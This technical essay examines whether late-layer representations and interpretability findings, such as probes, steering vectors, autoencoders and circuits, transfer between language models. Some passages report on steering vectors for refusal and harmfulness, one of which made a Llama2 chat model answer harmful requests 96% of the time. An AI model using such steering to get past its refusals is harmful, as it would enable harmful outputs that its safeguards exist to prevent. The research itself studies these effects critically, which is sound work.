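The way networks learn may also favour changes in late layers. Backpropagation, which computes how to adjust the weights, starts at the output and works backwards. A reviewer of the 2020 study suggested that this naturally changes the top layers most. Wu and colleagues agreed, but added that in later work XLNet gained more from fine-tuning its middle layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning most affects layers where the model's representation already changes sharply from one layer to the next. The pretrained model's structure may therefore help determine which layers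 fine-tuning affects most, whatever the new task is.

### Specialised last layers can still be alike

If the last layer serves mainly the training objective, it should be less useful for other purposes. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, using each layer's output to represent the texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, a state-space model. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the pretraining objective.

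Skean and colleagues used image models to check whether the objective is responsible. In a model that predicts image patches one after another, much as GPT predicts tokens, accuracy also peaked in the middle layers. In four image models with other objectives, accuracy kept rising towards the last layers. They conclude that predicting in sequence is the main cause. But one of those four, BEiT, learns by filling in masked patches, much as BERT fills in masked words. BERT, unlike BEiT, did not perform best in its last layers, so the type of objective can't be the whole explanation.

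These studies didn't compare seeds, and their results can't replace such a comparison. The last layers of two models trained from different seeds might specialise in exactly the same way. Both layers would then be poor at clustering texts, yet the CKA between them could be 1.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measured how representations change from layer to layer in 31 models. Twenty-five were embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for search and comparison, and six were ordinary base models. For each text i, they compared its set of nearest neighbours N at one layer with the set at the next:

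retention(i) = (number of texts in both sets) / (number of texts in either set)

A retention of 1 means the neighbours stayed the same. The paper also measured how sharply the main directions of variation turn over three successive layers, and recorded the relative depth of the sharpest turn.

| Models | Depth of the sharpest turn | Retention in the last third minus the first third |
|---|---|---|
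| 13 embedding models built on encoders | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| 12 embedding models built on decoders | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| 6 base models | 0.78 | +0.121 |

The two groups of embedding models serve the same purpose, but those built on decoders look more like the base models. So the kind of model and its pretraining seem to affect the pattern more than the final training objective. In decoders, neighbours also change less in the last third of the network than in the first, although an average over a third could hide a large change in the last block.

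This study also follows each model separately, so it can't show whether two seeds end up with the same neighbours.

### Evidence from image networks

The closest match to what this explanation predicts comes from vision. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) trained four types of image classifier from different seeds and aligned the corresponding layers with three kinds of map: reordering the neurons, rotation or reflection, and any linear map. For all three, alignment was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. Since it fell even with an unrestricted linear map, different coordinates can't be the full explanation in these networks. Rotations did nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps, so stretching and shearing contributed little.

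They then showed the networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Early layers stayed as well aligned as they were on ordinary images, but deeper layers diverged in proportion to how far the images departed from the training data. Deep layers were also better aligned on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately, whereas Usama and Chang found that language models agreed more on problems that few of them solved.

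Different features could produce this divergence. In the film-review example, sarcastic praise would change model A's feature but might not change model B's. The two features would then agree less often than on ordinary reviews, even though neither model had changed.

This may not apply to language models, for two reasons. Choosing among 100 image classes constrains a model's final state less than choosing from a large vocabulary does. And in Wolfram and Schein's test, random characters, which are very different from ordinary text, reduced similarity in the middle layers but not in the late ones. Kapoor and colleagues also compared seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on English sentences and describe their results as robust in language models, but their evidence on altered inputs comes from images.

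They also found that almost all the alignment between networks appeared in the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. They attribute the alignment mainly to the shared images and architecture. If so, training on the same task contributes less to the similarity between models than one might expect.

### Can this be separated from the output head?

A pretrained language model's task is to predict the next token, so features learned for the task are largely the same thing as computation for the output head. For example, a late neuron that raises the logits of years is both a feature learned for the task and part of that computation.

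A linear map can help distinguish different features from different coordinates. It should fit well between two final layers if only the coordinates differ, as it did between sizes of GPT-2. The identifiability theorem rules out different features at the final layer if two models make identical predictions, but two seeds can have the same average error and still make different predictions, so their features can still differ. Features can differ more a few layers earlier, where two models could use different evidence to arrive at the same prediction. For pretrained decoders, different features therefore explain differences somewhat before the output better than they explain a sudden drop in similarity at the last layer.

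*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, that had different heads but performed the same tasks. One produced action tokens from a fixed list, and the other produced continuous numbers. Their hidden states differed mainly in the last third of the network, and the type of head affected late layers more than the choice of robot tasks did. This suggests that the form of the output matters more than what the model has to do. But changing the head also changed the training objective, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects.

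Testing a map between two models on text unlike the text it was fitted on would be a cleaner test. A map fitted on news articles should also work on computer code if the models make the same predictions in different coordinates, but it should get worse as the text becomes less similar if they use different features. The rotations that aligned five models' final layers failed on mathematical and logical notation. This is consistent with different features, but it could also happen if only the coordinates differ, because ordinary sentences provide little information about directions that vary mainly in notation. Fitting the map on a mixture that includes some notation, then testing it on new examples, would help distinguish the two explanations.

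## Do interpretability findings at late layers transfer between models?

Some late-layer findings transfer, at least between sizes of one model family. Researchers have moved probes and steering vectors between the late layers of related models with simple linear maps, often with modest losses. A steering vector is added to a model's hidden state during generation to push the output towards a concept such as happiness. The evidence for transfer between families is weaker, and most of it comes from middle layers. Feature dictionaries transfer only partly, and the prediction that late-layer circuits don't transfer is based on CKA scores rather than direct tests.

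### What each kind of finding needs

| Finding | Example | What the two models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | suppression neurons become common near the end | similar work at a similar depth |
| Probe or steering vector | one direction separates true from false statements | a linear relation that is accurate along that direction |
| Dictionary of features | a sparse autoencoder's list of directions | a linear relation that is accurate along many directions, and a reproducible dictionary |
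| Circuit | one head copies a name that another head has found | parts with matching roles, connected in the same way |

A location can transfer even if the hidden states don't match. GPT-2 models trained from different seeds had their suppression neurons in the same layers, although few individual neurons matched. But locations can also shift between models in the same family. In *PRISM*, a tool-use study unrelated to the mid-training study of the same name, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where a probe best predicts that a model is about to propose a harmful action. Counting from zero, this layer was relatively later in Llama-3.1-70B (78 of 80) than in Llama-3.1-8B (26 of 32), but relatively earlier in the larger Ministral 3 model (20 of 40) than in the smaller one (21 of 34). They chose each layer using only 16 scenarios, so if a probe works about equally well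 at many layers, which one came out best may be partly luck.

Probes and steering vectors need different maps. Suppose model B holds the same states as model A but with the second coordinate doubled, so that (x, y) becomes (x, 2y). A probe with weights (1, 1) computes x + y in model A. To get the same number in model B, it needs the weights (1, ½). A steering vector (1, 1) adds one to each coordinate in model A, and the equivalent in model B is (1, 2). In general, if h_B = M h_A and M has an inverse,

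- steering vector: v_B = M v_A
- probe: w_B = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w_A

The two rules agree only if M is a rotation or reflection. A steering vector is a difference between two states, so any constant offset between the models cancels.

A map could explain 99% of the variance and still entirely miss the direction that matters, if that direction carries 1% of the variance.

### Swapping the last states of two BERT models

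Ren and colleagues tested transfer at the last layer directly by feeding one fine-tuned BERT's last hidden states into another's classifier. They did this for MNLI, film reviews (SST-2), and sentence pairs that may be paraphrases (MRPC). The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread they report.

| Task | Invertible network | Linear regression | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (3 labels) | 75.8 ± 9.0 | 37.2 ± 24.3 | 33.6 ± 0.4 |
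| SST-2 (2 labels) | 74.0 ± 15.6 | 54.1 ± 31.3 | 50.4 ± 1.2 |
| MRPC (2 labels) | 86.3 ± 1.1 | 45.9 ± 28.5 | 52.9 ± 2.5 |

This tests only a small part of the hidden state, because two or three labels are far too few to meet the diversity condition. A map needs to be right along only one or two directions to score well, so the invertible network's high scores don't show that the rest of the two models' states match.

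The low averages for linear regression do not show that a linear map loses the information. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one pair of models must have scored below 40% on film reviews. On a balanced task with two labels, a score that low means the mapped states still carried the answer but the second classifier reversed the labels, which should not happen with a properly fitted regression.

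The fit also looks unusual. A regression with 768 weights per output and 1,600 training sentences should overfit. If the leftover differences are random, its test error should be nearly twice its training error. On MNLI, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.102 and 0.100. Regularisation or a problem with centring could explain this. The experiment needs repeating before it can count as evidence that late-layer findings don't transfer linearly between seeds.

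### Probes between small decoders

The informal 2026 test that found a sharp drop in CKA between families also included linear maps. Its author trained a probe to predict the next token from the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, then used a linear map to apply it to Llama-3.2-3B. The transferred probe was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a probe trained directly on the larger model.

Restricting the map to a few directions sharply reduced this accuracy. It was 19.1% with a map of rank 4, which can pass on only four independent directions, 47.7% with rank 128 and 51.2% with rank 256. Predicting tokens evidently requires hundreds of directions, whereas a probe for a single topic needs far fewer. With a map of rank 128, a probe that recognises sports news reached 97%, compared with 98.6% for the larger model's own probe.

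Other properties transferred less well, even within the Llama family. A probe for positive film reviews reached 66.7% with a map fitted on general text and 81.1% with a map fitted on the reviews. The larger model's own probe reached 86.2%. General text may vary too little in sentiment for a map to learn how the models represent it.

The results were much weaker between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The sports probe reached 71.3% and a probe for toxic text 63.6%, while the film-review probe was near chance. The probes used the pair of layers with the highest CKA, which is some way before the end, so they don't test the last layer. A map fitted on the news articles themselves scored only 50.2% on the sports task, far below the map fitted on general text, which suggests overfitting or a mistake.

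The next-token comparison between these two families was harder still. On the 500 most frequent tokens that the two vocabularies share, the transferred probe was right 4.9% of the time. The two models' own next tokens agreed only 10.3% of the time, which limits how well any transferred probe could do, so this probe achieved about half of what was possible.

But 10.3% is implausibly low. The models' own probes were right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time. If both had been predicting the same next token in the same text, they would have agreed at least 66.8 + 75.3 − 100 = 42.1% of the time. A likely cause is that the two tokenizers split the text differently, so the tenth token, for example, falls at different points in the sentence. The map would then have learned from mismatched pairs of states, and the cross-family result may be due more to this misalignment than to Gemma and Qwen themselves.

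### Steering vectors between families

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report much stronger transfer between families. They took steering vectors for eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy, harmfulness and fear, from the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They converted each vector for use in another model with a linear map fitted by least squares. Without steering, Llama2 gave no harmful answers to 50 harmful requests. With a vector converted from Qwen2, it gave harmful answers 96% of the time, the same rate as with its own vector.

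The paper's text gives 4 failures in 216 cases, but its table has only 108 entries for transferred vectors. The total is 216 only if the baselines and the models' own vectors are included. In 10 of the 108 entries, the model scores lower than it does without steering. The model's own steering vector also lowers the score in all 10 cases, so the steering failed rather than the transfer.

More seriously, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on the same texts that defined the steering vector. For seven of the concepts, the vector is the average difference between states for texts that express the concept and states for texts that don't. Let X hold the source model's states for these texts, one row per text, and let Y hold the target model's.

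1. The steering vector is a weighted sum of the rows of X, so it can be written as cᵀX. The target's own vector is cᵀY, with the same weights c.
2. If there are fewer texts than dimensions and the rows of X are linearly independent, least squares finds a map M with XM = Y exactly.
3. The transferred vector is then cᵀXM = cᵀY, which is the target model's own steering vector.

No step requires the models to be similar. The result would be the same if the source model gave each text a list of random numbers. Each concept had at most 1,000 examples, or 2,000 texts if each example is a pair, which is fewer than the models' 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. The scores fit this explanation. In Llama2, the probability of answers matching the survival instinct concept was 60.00% with the model's own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% with the two transferred ones.

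A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B produced harmful answers at most 54% of the time in that model, but 86 to 88% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model. The same argument may explain why it worked better in the larger model. For harmfulness and three other concepts, the vector is the main direction of variation among the differences rather than their average. The map then produces a weighted combination of the target model's own differences, which may be close to the target's own vector but need not equal it.

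Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. By the same count, 22 of the 108 transferred vectors now gave a lower score than no steering. Across the six pairs of models, the average share of harmful answers fell from 94% to 51%, compared with 0 to 4% without steering. Some of the steering effect therefore transfers between these families, but much less than the headline results suggest.

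Most of this evidence concerns the middle of the network. For seven concepts, Huang and colleagues used layer 13 of 32 in the Llama models and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2. For happiness and fear, they steered many layers at once, up to layer 27 in Llama and layer 23 in Qwen2, so the effect of the late layers can't be separated from that of the earlier ones.

### Steering vectors within a family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted their maps on 180,000 samples of web text to avoid having too few texts. Within each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, they took two sizes of model and trained a linear map with an offset in each direction. They also penalised each pair of maps for changing a model's states on a round trip to the other model and back.

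One experiment on Gemma 2 connected the input of layer 20 of 26 in the 2-billion-parameter model with the input of layer 33 of 42 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Both layers are more than three quarters of the way through. Each model was then steered into answering English prompts in another language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language.

| Language | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B vector | 2B with its own vector | 2B with the 9B vector |
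|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |

Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. With the same maps at the same layers, German transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while Czech hardly transferred at all. This pattern makes sense because errors along a direction add little to the least-squares loss if the training text rarely varies along it. A transfer can therefore fail because of the text used to fit the map.

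The smaller model's French vector worked in the 9-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's own French vector barely did. A model's own vector can therefore be a poor baseline, which makes a transferred vector look good by comparison.

They also stitched the two models in each pair together and measured how well the combined model predicted text, using the average negative log probability of the correct token (lower is better).

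| Pair | Depth | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | middle | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | middle | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | about three quarters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A large model that starts from a small model's states is unlikely to do better than the small model. In GPT-2 the combined model did almost exactly as well as the small model, while in Gemma it was worse by 0.76. The Gemma pair is the only one joined late in the network, but it also differs in family, size and training, so its worse result isn't good evidence that late states transfer worse.

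Bonás and colleagues come closest to the last layer with their Llama pair. They fitted a linear map from layer 26 of the 8-billion-parameter model to layer 78 of the 70-billion-parameter one, then used it to transfer a direction associated with harmful tool calls. They fitted the map using only harmless requests, so the exact-fit argument doesn't apply. They report that the mapped directions changed behaviour in larger models of up to 70 billion parameters.

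Only one block follows layer 78, so a vector added there acts almost directly on the logits. It could work just by making certain tokens more likely, such as those that begin a tool call. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, which would make this effect easy to transfer. Successful transfer so close to the output therefore doesn't show that the models reach their decisions in the same way.

Two earlier studies support transfer between models of different widths. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering GPT-2 and Llama 3 models with vectors transferred from other models by a least-squares map. According to Bonás and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to move safety interventions from smaller to larger models. Chen and colleagues describe both studies as mapping between the models' final residual streams. This is consistent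 with late-layer transfer, but it doesn't show whether transfer works better or worse in late layers than in earlier ones.

### Dictionaries of features

Transferring a whole sparse autoencoder between models is harder than transferring one direction. Chen and colleagues did it by mapping the large model's state to the small model, applying the small model's autoencoder, and mapping the reconstructed state back. Because the maps are linear apart from an offset, the three steps combine into a single autoencoder for the large model without further training.

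Transferring the autoencoders raised the share of variance they failed to reconstruct from 17% to 52% in Pythia, from 11% to 39% in GPT-2, and from 21% to 42% in Gemma 2. Part of this loss is unavoidable because a transferred autoencoder can use only as many independent directions as the small model has dimensions. The Gemma pair, which was joined latest in the network, had the smallest increase but did worst in the stitching test above, so there is no consistent sign that late layers transfer worse.

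The transferred autoencoders were still useful as a starting point. In Pythia, training from one of them took 30 to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from random weights.

Chen and colleagues also examined which features transferred in GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about pets. They classed features active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Whether one late-layer semantic feature transfers is therefore a poor guide to whether another will.

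Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which also complicates comparing separately trained dictionaries. If a feature appears in only one model's dictionary, the other model may still represent it, but its autoencoder may have divided the information differently. Using a map to transfer a single dictionary between models avoids this problem.

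### A boundary between early and late findings?

Usama and Chang argue that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads and the recall of facts, should generalise across models because CKA is high (0.875) before the "decision" layer. They argue that findings about reasoning circuits in late layers are unlikely to generalise because CKA there is low (0.274).

Their own baseline undermines the first half of this argument. Models with random weights, which have no learned circuits for recalling facts, had an average CKA of 0.864, almost the same as the 0.875 measured before the decision layer. A CKA of 0.875 is therefore not enough to conclude that two models share such circuits.

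The second half also fails, because low CKA doesn't rule out an accurate linear map, which is all that a probe needs. Gorbett and Jana found that one model's output head could sometimes use another model's hidden states from the last one or two layers, but not from earlier layers. For findings that can transfer through a linear map, this is almost the opposite of the proposed boundary. Circuits, however, depend on how particular heads and neurons interact, which a similarity score for whole hidden states measures poorly at any depth.

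Usama and Chang also tested whether information about correctness transfers between models. They trained a probe on one model's intermediate layers to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then used the probe to do the same for a second model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% after they shuffled the labels.

Always guessing the second model's more common outcome is a stricter baseline. Its accuracy averages 62.9%, about three percentage points below the probe's. Like the probe that locates the "decision" layer, this one may only detect which benchmark a problem comes from.

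It is also unclear how Usama and Chang applied the probes. The models' coordinates don't correspond, and many of the models differ in width, but they describe no map between the models. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how they solved this.

To test whether the models use this information, they removed the directions that the probe relied on from a model's hidden states and counted how many answers changed. On problems that all 14 models had solved, only 1.5% of answers changed. There were five such problems, so if they tested every model, that is about one answer out of 70.

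They repeated the test with eight models, using 60 to 100 problems per model that at least ten models had solved. Between 3% and 7% of the answers changed, with an average of 5.5%. They conclude that the shared information has little effect on the models' answers. But a probe with a yes-or-no output has a single weight vector, so the test may have removed only one direction out of thousands, and the model could hold the same information in others. A direction that signals an easy problem also needn't determine which answer the model gives. Removing random directions for comparison would show whether that changes fewer answers.

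Each of these removals involved only one model, so they can't show whether a late circuit in one model has a counterpart in another. Usama and Chang's boundary is therefore a hypothesis, which someone could test by looking for the same late circuit independently in several families.

Chen and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, though in the middle of the network. They found a feature in GPT-2 small that makes a later attention head put more of its attention on the first token, which effectively switches the head off. When they mapped the feature into GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head and the opposite effect on another. The feature's role carried over, but it also had connections in the larger model that could not be predicted from the smaller one.

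### How to check a late-layer finding

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the second-to-last layer of one model that separates confident from hesitant answers. The following procedure tests how well the finding transfers to other models.

1. **Repeat it on several seeds.** Find the direction again from scratch in each run, with the same data and method. The PolyPythias models are suitable for this. If the finding doesn't recur between seeds, there is little point in testing other families.
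2. **Fit a map on general text.** Use many times more positions than the models have dimensions, and keep the texts that defined the finding out of the fit. Leave out the first token and read both models before the final normalisation. If the tokenizers differ, pair positions where both models have read exactly the same characters. Fit one map in each direction, because probes and steering vectors need different ones.
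3. **Score the map on held-out inputs, along the direction itself.** If w is the probe in model A and M maps model B's states to model A's, compute w · (M h_B) and w · h_A for each new text and correlate the two. Do this on general text and again on answers that vary in confidence. A map that works on the first but not the second probably needs more varied training text.
4. **Test behaviour.** Apply the probe to the second model without retraining it, or add the mapped steering vector and see whether the answers become more hesitant. Compare the result with the second model's own probe or vector, and with a random direction of the same length.
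5. **Do the same at an earlier layer.** Use the same texts and the same kind of map, and look for the direction afresh at that layer. Without this comparison, a poor result can't be blamed on late layers.

For step 4, a raw percentage can be misleading because guessing already gets some answers right. A better figure is

recovered share = (transferred score − chance) / (own score − chance)

The film-review probe transferred between two Llama models scored 66.7%, which is 77% of the 86.2% that the larger model's own probe scored. But chance is 50%, so the transferred probe recovered only 46% of the other probe's margin above chance (16.7 of 36.2 points).

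| Late layer | Earlier layer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| transfers | transfers | the models share the property through much of the network |
| fails | transfers | the models diverge late in how they represent it |
| transfers | fails | the shared part is close to the output, perhaps in the choice of tokens |
| fails | fails | the models differ from early on, or the map or its training text is inadequate |

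If the map scores well in step 3 but steering has no effect, the second model probably represents confidence along that direction without using it to determine its output.

Steps 2 and 3 don't apply to a circuit. Instead, the researcher has to identify candidate heads and neurons in each model by what they do, for example by which tokens they make more likely, then disable them one at a time. If the same roles and connections appear in several seeds and at least one other family, the circuit has transferred, regardless of the CKA between the layers.
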